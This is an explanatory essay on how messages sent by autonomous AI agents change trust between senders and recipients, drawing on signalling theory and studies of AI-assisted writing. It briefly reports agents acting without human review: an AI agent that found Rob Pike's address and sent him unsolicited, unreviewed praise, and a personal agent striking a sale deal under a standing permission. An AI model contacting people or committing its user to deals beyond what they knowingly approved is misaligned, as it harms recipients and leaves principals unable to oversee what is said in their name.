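# How messages sent by AI agents change trust between people

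## When an AI agent sends a message for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending an email or booking a trip, without step-by-step instructions from a person. Some people now let agents write to colleagues, customers and strangers for them. Fast Company's *Your AI is emailing my AI—and nobody’s in charge* describes an ordinary case. A colleague of the article's author received a courteous, professional email about a project he shared with someone else. The email gave the project's status, the next steps and the person responsible for each. An AI agent had written all of it on someone's behalf.

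The *principal* is the person in whose name an agent writes, and the *recipient* is the person who gets the message. The agent acts for the principal, roughly as a lawyer or an accountant might. Before agents, the recipient of a project update could assume that the sender knew what was in it, more or less meant it, and had thought it worth sending. When an agent sends the update, none of this is certain. How much the uncertainty damages trust between the two people depends on which tasks the agent took over.

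### Composing, reading and sending

The colleague in the story also used AI. He pasted the email into a chatbot and sent the reply it drafted. But he saw his reply and chose to send it, while the person whose agent sent the email may never have seen that email.

Sending a message involves composing the words, reading them over, and deciding that they should go to a particular person. With an ordinary letter, the same person does all three jobs. AI tools can take over these jobs separately, which gives three modes.

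| Mode | Who composes | Who reads it before it goes | Who decides to send this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | The sender, with corrections from AI | The sender | The sender |
| Drafting | The AI | The sender, often at a skim | The sender |
| Agent-sent | The AI agent | Possibly nobody | The agent, under a permission the principal gave earlier |

Fast Company describes the modes as points on a spectrum and warns that people move gradually from one to another without deciding to. One estate agent who runs nine inboxes with an AI tool admitted that she "sometimes" lets it think for her.

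When AI polishes or drafts a message that the sender then reads and sends, the message is *AI-assisted*. A message is *agent-sent* only if the principal has not read it, regardless of whose software sends it. An email that an agent writes and the principal reads and approves is therefore AI-assisted. If the principal approves forty such emails in a row without reading them, all forty are agent-sent.

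### AI-mediated communication and trust

The standard academic term, AI-mediated communication, covers all three modes. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The definition includes both a spelling correction and a week of correspondence that the principal never opens. A conversation with Siri or Alexa doesn't qualify, because neither represents another person.

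Hancock and his co-authors sorted such systems along several dimensions, two of which are easy to confuse. *Magnitude* is how much of a message the AI changes. *Autonomy* is how far the AI can work on messages without the sender's supervision. A chatbot that drafts a whole email for someone to check has high magnitude and low autonomy. Gmail's suggested replies are similar on a small scale, since the user picks one, edits it or ignores it. The examples of high autonomy were personalised birthday wishes, scheduling and online dating conversations, most of which future systems might handle unsupervised. Personal agents increase autonomy, and a study that varies only how much of the text AI wrote does not measure the effect of that increase.

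The usual starting point for defining trust is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The recipient of the project email trusts the principal if he plans his week around a date in it without calling to check. The paper distinguishes trust from the grounds for it, which are the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. An agent could plausibly improve how the recipient sees the principal on one of these and worsen it on another. For example, a principal whose agent answers every email within a minute may look more competent but less caring.

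Much of the public argument about trusting AI agents concerns whether people can trust the agents that work for them, rather than whether they can trust each other. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz would like help with administrative chores but does not trust commercial agents with email accounts or banking details, partly because they might go beyond their instructions. In *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Jeff Hancock worried that an agent belonging to Google may serve interests that conflict with those of the person using it.

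The recipient may be confident that the agent got every date right and still think less of the principal for not writing personally. Or he may completely distrust the software but keep full faith in the principal, whom he can phone. We learn little about either case by asking people in a survey whether they trust AI agents.

A well-written message doesn't necessarily make people trust its sender. The insurer Allstate now uses generative AI to draft the emails it sends about claims, roughly 50,000 a day. According to Fast Company, these emails were clearer, more empathetic and freer of jargon than the ones its staff had been sending. But that comparison only covers the writing. A policyholder who liked an email and then learned that AI had drafted it might think better or worse of Allstate.

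### Personal agents in late 2026

In 2020 Stanford HAI described AI that sends messages with minimal human involvement as "down the line". By the end of 2026, Meta and OpenAI both offered personal agents to the public, and some people had built their own. Fast Company cites the founder of an Arizona glassware business whose agent sorts his inbox and responds to some supply-chain problems by itself.

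Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send messages. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email.

Muse does not ask for approval before every action, so it may send emails that its user has neither read nor individually approved. A separate program called the Sentinel inspects whatever leaves the virtual machine Muse runs on and, according to SiliconANGLE, checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that lower-risk tasks go ahead without a new request if the user has authorised them before, and that a permission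 can cover one transaction, a whole service or a period of time. Meta's executives wanted to avoid constant requests because people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

Whether Muse sends a particular message without asking the user depends on the channel and on what the user has already agreed to. Muse should normally ask before sending an email, but it may not ask on other channels. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* describes a Toronto man who found this out when Muse struck a deal with a buyer under an "always allow" permission.

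OpenAI's counterpart, a line of agents called dots, followed at the end of September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI writes there that users will feel the real value of dots when one delivers work as if they had finished it themselves, before they thought of asking. That promise is attractive to a principal but awkward for a recipient, because the closer an agent comes to keeping it, the fewer signs there are in the text that an agent wrote it.

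The two companies have similar approaches to permissions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users also choose what a dot does on its own, and they can review its work or pause it. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and announced that ChatGPT Enterprise has them on by default (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

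All of these controls are between the user and the agent. Meta promises the user a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. The launch announcement contains nothing about telling the recipient that Muse wrote to them.

It is hard to say how often people receive messages sent by AI agents. The available survey figure is about writing with AI. Fast Company reports that Gallup found more than half of US employees use AI at work, with writing and editing the most common use, at 51%. The article's subtitle gives the share of US workers who use AI to write their messages as half, which looks too high. The 51% seems to be a share of employees who use AI, so the share of all employees would be somewhat more than a quarter, and writing and editing presumably includes reports and slides as well as messages. The same article describes an email that comes entirely from an agent as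 "still relatively unusual".

### Studies of drafting and the case of sending

Researchers know much more about AI-assisted messages than about agent-sent ones. In a typical experiment, participants read a text labeled as written by AI or with its help, imagine that it came from a manager or a friend, and rate the sender. Stanford HAI describes an early study with a similar design, in which researchers told readers that Airbnb host profiles had been written by people or with help from AI, then asked how much they trusted the hosts.

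Such experiments isolate the effect of a single belief well, but the experimenter supplies that belief. Hancock and colleagues noted that AI's part in a message commonly goes undisclosed, and a recipient who sees no label may never think about AI at all. Participants also have no history with an imagined manager and lose nothing by trusting one wrongly. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treated vulnerability as central to trust, so ratings from these scenarios are only a rough measure of trust. In most of these experiments, the sender in the story has also at least seen the text, which may not be true when an agent sends the message.

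Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues studied something closer to agent-sent messages in *Delegating (or not) to machines*. They focused on AI assistants that interact with employees on a leader's behalf, and excluded AI that helps a leader compose or edit because they considered the levels of autonomy fundamentally different. The paper reports four preregistered studies with 2,507 participants in total. In the first, 206 managers in US organisations read about AI assistants that regularly contact employees and collect feedback for their manager. The managers imagined their own company offering one and reported how likely they would be to use it instead of asking their staff directly.

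Across the four studies, leaders were reluctant to hand such conversations over to AI. The consistent reason was that they felt their role required them to show care. A wish to keep control mattered more in some settings than in others. A comparison with human assistants indicated that the reluctance was specific to AI. Leaders were also more reluctant about sensitive issues than about operational ones.

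This evidence is about delegation itself, but it comes from the people who would do the delegating. Managers may be right or wrong that their staff would take an AI assistant as a sign of indifference, and only the staff could show which. The first study also relies on another imagined scenario.

Findings about drafting may also apply to sending, because a message drafted by AI or sent by an agent takes the principal little effort and uses words that aren't the principal's own. If recipients think less of a sender for either reason when AI drafts a message, they have the same grounds when an agent sends one.

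A person who skims a draft before sending it has had the chance to catch a mistake, so the recipient can fairly say later, "You told me Thursday." When an agent sends a message that the person it acts for hasn't read, that person may truthfully answer that they had no idea. The message is then no longer good evidence of what they knew or believed when it went out, and they haven't endorsed its words by reading and approving them.

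An agent can also send a message that its principal never decided to send. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a condolence note has still thought of the bereaved person and chosen to send the note. But an agent with general permission to keep up with contacts might write and send one after finding a death notice, and the principal may not know that anyone has died. The principal decided only to grant the permission, perhaps weeks earlier and with no particular recipient in mind.

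A condolence message sent by an AI agent may well reduce trust at least as much as one that a person drafted with AI and sent themselves. This is less clear for a message about a delivery date. People rarely resent an automatic out-of-office reply, even though nobody chose to send it to them in particular, because they understand what it is. Recipients who know that an agent handles someone's scheduling might likewise treat its emails as clerical output that reveals little about that person. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to keep the text and the AI authorship fixed and vary only whether the sender had read the message before it went out.

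## What a message tells the recipient about its sender

When someone thanks a colleague for covering a shift, the colleague may learn that the sender noticed what she did and is grateful, but she learns nothing new about the shift. People value thanks and apologies largely as evidence of what the sender thinks and feels. An agent can produce the same words, so we need to know why they are evidence when a person writes them.

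Philosophers call thanking, apologising and promising *speech acts*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, many speech acts express a psychological state. A promise, for example, expresses an intention, and an apology expresses regret. The act is sincere only if the speaker is in that state, but an insincere promise or apology still counts as one. The recipient of an apology therefore can't tell from the words alone whether the sender feels regret.

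*Self-Expression in Speech Acts* (Witek 2021) describes the philosopher Mitchell Green's account of why people learn about a speaker's mind from apologies and promises. On his account, apologies and promises have the function of giving others evidence of what the speaker thinks or feels, and norms of sincerity make them risky to fake. Green also holds that people can express a feeling only if they have it, so an insincere scowl only appears to express anger. By the same reasoning, an insincere apology only appears to express regret.

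At Christmas 2025, several well-known programmers received thank-you emails that did not express any person's gratitude. One recipient was Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison traced Pike's email to a non-profit called Sage, which had given a group of AI agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, chose Pike, found his address and sent him six paragraphs of appreciation that no person had reviewed. Pike was furious, partly about the resources that AI companies consume. Rich Hickey, in *Thanks AI!*, described a similar email as an attempt "to express an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever".

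The models signed these emails with their own names, so Pike and Hickey had no principal to distrust. A personal agent could send much the same text signed with its user's name, and the recipient would then have to work out whether the user felt any of what it expressed.

### Costly signals

Economists use signaling theory to explain how an act can be evidence of something nobody can see. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring. Any applicant can claim to be productive, so the employer looks for something that productive people find easier to acquire, such as education.

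Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers, one producing work worth 1 and the other producing work worth 2. Education costs the less productive workers 1 per unit and the more productive workers 0.5, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off with no education and a wage of 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer is therefore right that educated workers are more productive, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

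Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers this way. The sorting depends on the signal costing productive people less, which Spence called the critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An apology usually works a little differently, because a sorry person and a faker may give up the same amount to make it but expect different benefits. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) gives the example of two people who have each stolen a cupcake and could make an apology that requires some sacrifice. One wants a long and friendly relationship with the baker, so the apology is worth the sacrifice. The other will steal again tomorrow and would then need to make another one. In the paper's evolutionary model, guilty apology is more likely to emerge when people interact over a long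 period, when apologising doesn't require too much sacrifice, and when guilt is hard to fake.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, point out that honest signals need not burden the sender, because the potential loss from cheating is what keeps them honest. An apology that comes easily to a sorry person can still be good evidence of remorse, as long as it would be difficult or unprofitable for someone who wasn't sorry.

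The theory is hard to apply to ordinary messages because typing "I'm sorry" has never taken much effort. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* acknowledges that a bare apology isn't a costly signal, although an apology with compensation is. Yet bare apologies have some effect. In *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, Lev-Ari (2025) describes an experiment in which people betrayed by a partner in a game were more likely to resume cooperating if the partner apologised.

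Lev-Ari suggests that people put some of the effort of an apology into its wording. She compared 50 apologies on social media with other posts by the same people and found that the words in the apologies were about one letter longer. In a second study, 49 British participants ranked apologies with longer words as more apologetic than near-identical ones with shorter words. If readers do take long words as a sign of effort, the sign is very easy to fake, because a chatbot can write "exceedingly" as easily as "very". Lev-Ari used ChatGPT to generate the alternative versions for the second study.

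### The argument from mental proof

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply signalling theory directly to AI. A *mental proof*, in their terms, is an observable action that someone takes to certify an unobservable fact about their own mind. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who want to cooperate need to know things about each other's minds that they can't observe, such as intentions, values and understanding.
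2. If a person could gain by lying, their word alone isn't convincing. Reputation, social norms and punishment can make it so, but these are sometimes missing, for example between strangers.
3. An action can still be convincing if it would be impossible, or not worth the trouble, for someone who lacked the intention or understanding in question.
4. Many ordinary actions meet this condition because they take thought. Each person has only one brain, and attention that goes to one thing can't go to another.
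5. Generative AI lets anyone cheaply produce what used to require that thought.

It follows that many of these actions will prove less than they did, and some will prove nothing.

Costly signalling is one way to satisfy the third step. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow another way from cryptography, where a *proof of knowledge* lets one party convince another that they know something without revealing it. A good protocol lets anyone who has the knowledge succeed and makes success extremely unlikely for anyone who doesn't. Examiners do something similar when they infer from a student's answers to a few probing questions that the student understands the whole subject.

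A sincere apology combines proof of knowledge with evidence of effort. It has to identify who did what to whom, acknowledge the incident in detail, recognise the harm and accept that the behaviour broke a norm. Someone who can do all this presumably understands what went wrong. Working it out also takes effort, which a person who didn't value the relationship would be unlikely to make. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think an apology needs both elements, so a heartfelt one fails if it misdescribes the offence, and an accurate one fails if it looks rushed.

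Because of its second step, the argument applies less when the recipient has plenty of other evidence about the sender. Someone who has known the sender for twenty years doesn't need a thank-you note to prove anything. Wojtowicz and DeDeo therefore expect mental proof to matter most at the start of a relationship, in anonymous or infrequent dealings, and for claims that are hard to verify, such as a claim to care about someone. Apologies also matter between close friends, because the offence has given one of them a reason to doubt the other.

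People could also fake these signals before AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, mention a job candidate who has an experienced colleague write the cover letter, and an apology based on a template. But getting a favour from a colleague takes some effort, and readers have a reasonable chance of catching plagiarism or a ghostwriter. AI text takes little effort to produce and is much harder to identify.

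How much of the signal remains depends on whose effort AI reduces. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that a signal collapses if people who used to find it hard to send can now send it as easily as everyone else, but that it keeps some of its power if AI merely halves the effort for everybody. In Spence's example, if education cost everyone half as much, 1.5 units would cost a less productive worker only 0.75, leaving him with 1.25, so he would now get the education too. The employer could separate the groups again only by requiring between 2 and 4 units, twice as much as before. Similarly, senders would have to write longer and more elaborate thanks to make the same impression.

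### Job applications after ChatGPT

Some evidence of such a collapse comes from a real market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on the proposal.

Before language models became common, employers favored tailored proposals. On a platform where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's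 own AI tool, applicants tended to have spent less time on the more tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information about workers' ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

Employers may be able to adapt better than the simulation suggests. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also found that AI made cover letters on Freelancer less informative, but that employers gave more weight to past work on the platform in response. It found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. However, the data cover only six months of the AI tool's use. Past work may also be a poor substitute for an informative letter, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain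 only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

Most of these proposals were written with no more than some help from AI, and they were evidence of the sender's ability rather than feelings. I expect the same logic to apply to evidence of feelings, but people to adjust more slowly.

An employer eventually finds out whether the work was good and can revise what they believe about proposals, but someone who receives a thank-you message rarely finds out whether the sender was grateful.

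### How much an AI label weakens a message

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, measured the loss of information about the sender in personal messages written with AI. Earlier experiments had found that people see a sender as less warm (a judgment that covers traits such as kindness and trustworthiness) when a label discloses that AI helped with a greeting, a thank-you or an apology. Readers might take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or they might treat the message as weaker evidence that the sender is warm. Unpleasant messages, such as boasts, can help distinguish these explanations, because a label should make their senders seem colder only if readers take the use of AI itself as a sign of coldness.

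The measure they used is *diagnosticity*, which is how well a message separates senders who have a trait from senders who lack it. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as the sender did, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely), and then did the same for a cold person. If W is the rating for a warm person and C the rating for a cold one, the message's signal-validity score for warmth is:

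W ÷ (W + C)

Ratings of 6 and 2 give a score of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. A score of 0.50 means the message is no evidence of whether its sender is warm or cold, and anything lower means it suggests the sender is cold.

In the first study, 119 participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend, John. One of the two organised the fair and the other suggested changes. People at a community meeting then harshly criticised those changes. John sent a message that either apologised for his suggestions or blamed the participant for theirs. Half the participants also saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". In the second study, 280 participants rated John himself on a seven-point scale, and the messages also included ones in which he thanked the participant or bragged.

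| John's message | Validity score, no label | Validity score, AI label | John's warmth, no label | John's warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | – | – | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Brag | – | – | 4.08 | 4.31 |

ChatGPT generated all of these messages, including the ones without a label, so the differences come entirely from what readers believed about the text.

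The label made John seem clearly less warm when he thanked or apologised, but made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. This suggests that whether readers hold AI use against a sender's character depends on the message. The evidence that labels make cold messages less damaging is weaker. In the first study, the blame message's score did not change significantly (p = 0.21), although the label's effect differed significantly between apology and blame. In the second, John's perceived warmth rose by only 0.14 for blame and 0.23 for brags, and neither rise was significant.

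The small rises have at least two possible explanations. The label may have had less to weaken because the unlabelled blame message was fairly mild, scoring 0.39, much closer to 0.50 than the apology's score. Or readers may slightly dislike AI use in general, which may have offset some of the benefit to John when he was unpleasant. These explanations are hard to separate with only 33 to 36 people in each group.

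Participants who saw a label also explained why they thought John had used AI. Khadpe and colleagues sorted the 139 answers into categories, with a few answers counting twice, for a total of 145:

- 73 said that he needed help putting things into words
- 30 mentioned the sensitivity of the topic
- 22 said he was short of time
- 11 said he was lazy
- 9 took it as a sign of bad character or disregard for the other person

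Very few people concluded that John didn't care, even though they rated him less warm for his thanks and apologies. This is roughly what we would expect if they saw the messages as weak evidence of warmth rather than as evidence of coldness.

John's perceived competence fell from 4.70 without a label to 4.09 with one, and the fall did not differ significantly between types of message. Khadpe and colleagues link this to the most common explanation, that John couldn't find the words himself. A label may therefore make recipients doubt a sender's ability even when it doesn't change their view of the sender's character.

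All of this concerns AI-assisted messages from an imaginary friend, so the usual limits of such scenarios apply.

### From a score to a change of mind

We can use the ratings to estimate how far a message should move the recipient's opinion of the sender. By Bayes' rule, she takes her odds, before reading the message, that the sender is warm, and multiplies them by how many times more likely a warm person is than a cold one to send such a message. We estimate that multiplier as W ÷ C.

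Suppose she hardly knows the sender and thinks it equally likely that he is warm or cold. A score of 0.75 means that W is three times C, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and she should think there is a 75% chance that he is warm. A score of 0.50 means that W equals C, so the odds stay at 1:1, and she knows no more about his warmth than before she read the apology.

Now suppose he is a friend and she was already 90% sure he is warm, so her odds start at 9:1. The unlabelled apology raises them to 27:1, or about 96%, and the labelled one leaves her at 90%. Her confidence in the friend's warmth is therefore about 6 percentage points lower with the label than without it, compared with 25 points for the stranger. This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's view that mental proof matters most where people don't yet trust each other.

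Treating the ratings as probabilities is a simplification. The lowest rating on the scale is 1, not 0, so even a message that no cold person would send can't score above 0.90. No one checked that a participant who answers 6 thinks the behaviour twice as likely as one who answers 3. The average also hides disagreement. Individual scores for the labelled apology had a standard deviation of 0.21, so many participants must have thought it revealed something about John, in one direction or the other.

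The second study gives another reason not to take 0.50 too literally. John's warmth rating was about 4.75 when he sent labelled thanks or apologies, and between 4.2 and 4.3 when he sent labelled brags or blame. If a label removed all the information from a message, these ratings should have been equal. The stories behind the messages differed too, which might explain some of the gap, but people probably still learned something about him from the labelled messages.

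### When the agent would have written it anyway

Nobody in these studies received an agent-sent message, so this is an inference. Suppose an agent has permission to thank people who help its principal. It finds an email showing that a colleague, Dana, stayed late to fix a spreadsheet, and it sends her a warm, specific note. It would have sent the same note whether the principal was grateful, indifferent or unaware of what Dana did. If Dana knows this, the note gives her no reason to change her mind about whether the principal is grateful.

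Writing a more moving note doesn't help, because it would also be equally likely in all three cases, so the multiplier would still be 1.

John's labelled apology could still carry some information, because a person who isn't sorry might not bother to ask a chatbot for an apology, or might delete the draft. An automatic thank-you involves no such decision. Recipients could even come to think less of the principal for such notes, if they thought uncaring people were the most likely to automate their thanks. The score would then fall below 0.50, whereas the average score for John's apology did not.

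A person's decision to set up an agent, and the instructions they give it, can still reveal something about them. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, ran an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained for them as buyers or sellers. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The writers' personality traits affected how the agents behaved, although the agents had no direct information about the writers' characteristics.

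This seems right, and it means that an agent-sent message can still be evidence about the principal. If 60% of considerate people would tell an agent to thank those who help them, and only 30% of inconsiderate people would, then a recipient who starts from even odds and learns of the arrangement should put the chance that the principal is considerate at 67%. But she has learned about his general habits, not how he feels about the spreadsheet. A second note from the same agent adds no evidence, because it results from the same decision as the first.

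A specific instruction is better evidence. If the principal told the agent to thank Dana and to mention that she had missed her son's football match, he evidently knew what she had given up to do the favour. But Dana sees only the note, not the instruction. If the agent can read his email and calendar, it may have found out about the match by itself. The more an agent can access, the fewer details it could have learned only from its principal.

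Imas, Lee and Misra could detect the influence of individual principals because they matched the same agents with different counterparties and compared the results. Dana can't make that comparison with only one note. According to the part of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra also found that people differ in "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to act on one's own objectives. Their evidence comes from bargaining, but if the same is true of personal messages, a grateful person who is bad at instructing an agent could come across as colder than an indifferent person who is good at it.

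## Effort and care in personal and workplace messages

In signalling theory, the effort put into a note is evidence that the sender cares. People also seem to value a friend's effort for its own sake, as something the friend gives them along with the words. *Perceived effort* is how much time, thought and trouble a recipient believes the sender put into a message. It can differ from the sender's actual effort, and a recipient can perceive more effort in a badly written letter than in a good one.

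Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, use equity theory to explain why effort matters in friendship. The theory holds that people compare what they put into a relationship with what the other person puts in. The paper also takes from earlier research two kinds of effort that people value in those close to them, "discretionary investment", or going out of one's way when nothing requires it, and "personal craft", a willingness to make time for what the other person needs. People interviewed about their online friendships for *I'm Petting the Laptop, Which Has You Inside It* (2025) valued letters and small gifts for this kind of effort. One called them a physical representation of the two friends' care for each other.

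People may want effort in a personal message even when they don't need it as evidence that the sender cares. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows. He had just married her, which is much better evidence of commitment than any text, so a plausible reading is that she thought he owed her the work of writing the vows.

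### Where friends may get help

Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 people in the United States about 25 things that close friends do for each other. Each participant considered three of them and rated, on seven-point scales, how important it was that the friend act out of sincere effort, how subjective the activity was, and how much they would object if the friend used an AI system or an online community such as Reddit to do it.

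| What the friend does for you | Importance of sincere effort | Objection to AI | Objection to people online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes supportive messages when you are in need | 5.88 | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Writes you a birthday card | 4.82 | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Writes you a gratitude letter | 5.73 | 3.90 | 3.37 |
| Recommends jobs that suit your skills | 6.00 | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| Advises you on financial goals | 5.71 | 3.00 | 3.39 |
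| Recommends a news story | 4.46 | 2.85 | 2.62 |

Participants objected more to AI when sincere effort mattered more, by about a quarter of a point for each point of importance. They also objected more when the activity was more subjective. Together, these two factors explained only about 11% of the variation in the answers, and the table shows some exceptions. People thought that recommending jobs called for as much sincere effort as anything on the list, yet they didn't much mind a friend using AI for it. Presumably they wanted the friend to take the problem seriously and give a good answer, which AI might improve, whereas a birthday card doesn't answer a problem. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the estimates in each row are rough.

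Objections to AI and to help from other people were closely correlated (0.81). *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (Liu, Kang and Wei, 2023), by the same three researchers, reports a similar result for how people judge a particular friend. The researchers gave 208 participants a scenario in which a fictional close friend offered support, gave advice or celebrated their birthday, either alone, with help from AI or with help from another person. When the friend used AI, participants thought the friend had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and more uncertain about it. The effects of help from another person did not differ significantly from those of AI.

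The experiment had about 70 people for each kind of help, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between AI and human help. Still, it suggests that much of the damage comes from the friend doing less, whether a person or an AI does the rest. The managers Raveendhran and colleagues studied were reluctant to delegate to AI in particular, so people who delegate may distinguish more sharply between AI and human helpers than recipients do.

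### Love letters, recipes and computer code

*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on effort and AI. In six preregistered studies, 3,935 British participants judged people for using tools such as ChatGPT on tasks that included computer code, dinner recipes and daily schedules as well as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. According to the preprint, the studies also looked at whether the person used AI as a tool or handed it the whole task, and whether they acknowledged using it.

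Participants saw people who outsourced personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, and also thought less of the outsourced work. They were far less critical of outsourcing practical tasks such as writing code or a recipe, and they did not consistently judge a person's general character more harshly for putting in less effort.

Neither good writing nor honesty removed the penalty for using AI in personal messages, according to Collins. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the research group's own account of its work, adds that the penalty persisted when users gave good reasons for using AI and when they finished the task themselves. An article from the University of Guelph describes a "best-case" test in which the person asked AI only for ideas and feedback and was completely open about it. Participants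 still thought less of people who did this for love letters, vows and apologies.

Claessens and colleagues conclude that effort matters partly because people value the time and energy spent, and partly because outsourcing makes them think the sender cares less and is being less authentic. The second reason concerns evidence of the sender's care and authenticity, and resembles the loss of diagnosticity that Khadpe and colleagues measured. A sender who wants to avoid the penalty would have to address both reasons. A man who convincingly explains that he was ill that week might persuade his girlfriend that he still cares, but she wouldn't have a letter that he had worked on.

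All of this evidence is about AI-assisted messages or tasks, although having ChatGPT write an entire love letter is close to what an agent does.

### Congratulations from a supervisor

Employees notice when a manager's praise takes no effort, though they don't expect their manager to write like a close friend. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman's survey of 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States. Each participant read one of eight scenarios about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. The email came from either the participant or their supervisor, and AI assistance ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt. The researchers highlighted the text that AI had written or edited.

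In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% of participants considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used a little AI to write a message, but only 40% to 52% did when the supervisor had used a lot. The share who considered the message professional also fell, from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Yet participants rated heavily assisted messages as no less effective, and sometimes slightly more effective. Coman and Cardon's earlier *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, a study of 887 working adults, also found that professionals generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably, whether or not the researchers disclosed the source.

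HR Dive quotes one participant who wrote that it looked very bad to praise a team, ask it to do even more, and then not "be bothered to write the praise/request yourself". But most participants said they were comfortable with supervisors using AI for such a message, even when AI wrote most of it. People may tolerate a practice at work and still think a little less of a boss who adopts it.

Participants were much more lenient about their own AI use, which they rated about the same at every level of assistance. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon explains that employees assume they would read through their own email and make sure it sounded like them, but imagine that a manager didn't want to take the time to think the message through. If he's right, some participants already suspected the manager of barely reading the email,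 and a message sent by an agent would confirm that suspicion.

### Routine information and personal letters

In its account of the survey, the University of Florida says AI may be fine for meeting reminders and factual announcements but advises managers to write praise, congratulations and personal feedback mostly themselves. HR Dive reported this advice as a finding of the survey. But every participant read a congratulatory email, so the survey couldn't compare the two kinds of message. Cardon says his other research found a larger gap for emotional emails than for informational ones.

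Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) tested such a contrast in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Their 261 Japanese participants each read four texts from a set of 18 and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the relevant sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and a person had made small corrections.

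The researchers compared letters to another person, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, with factual texts such as a news report or instructions for new equipment. Readers thought less of the writer in both cases, and more so as AI's stated share of the writing rose. On a seven-point scale, letter writers lost about half a point more than writers of factual texts on each statement about how caring and likable they were, and about a third of a point more on trustworthiness, but about a third of a point less on competence. A friend in hospital mostly wants to know that the writer cares, and depends less on the writer's competence than someone following equipment instructions does.

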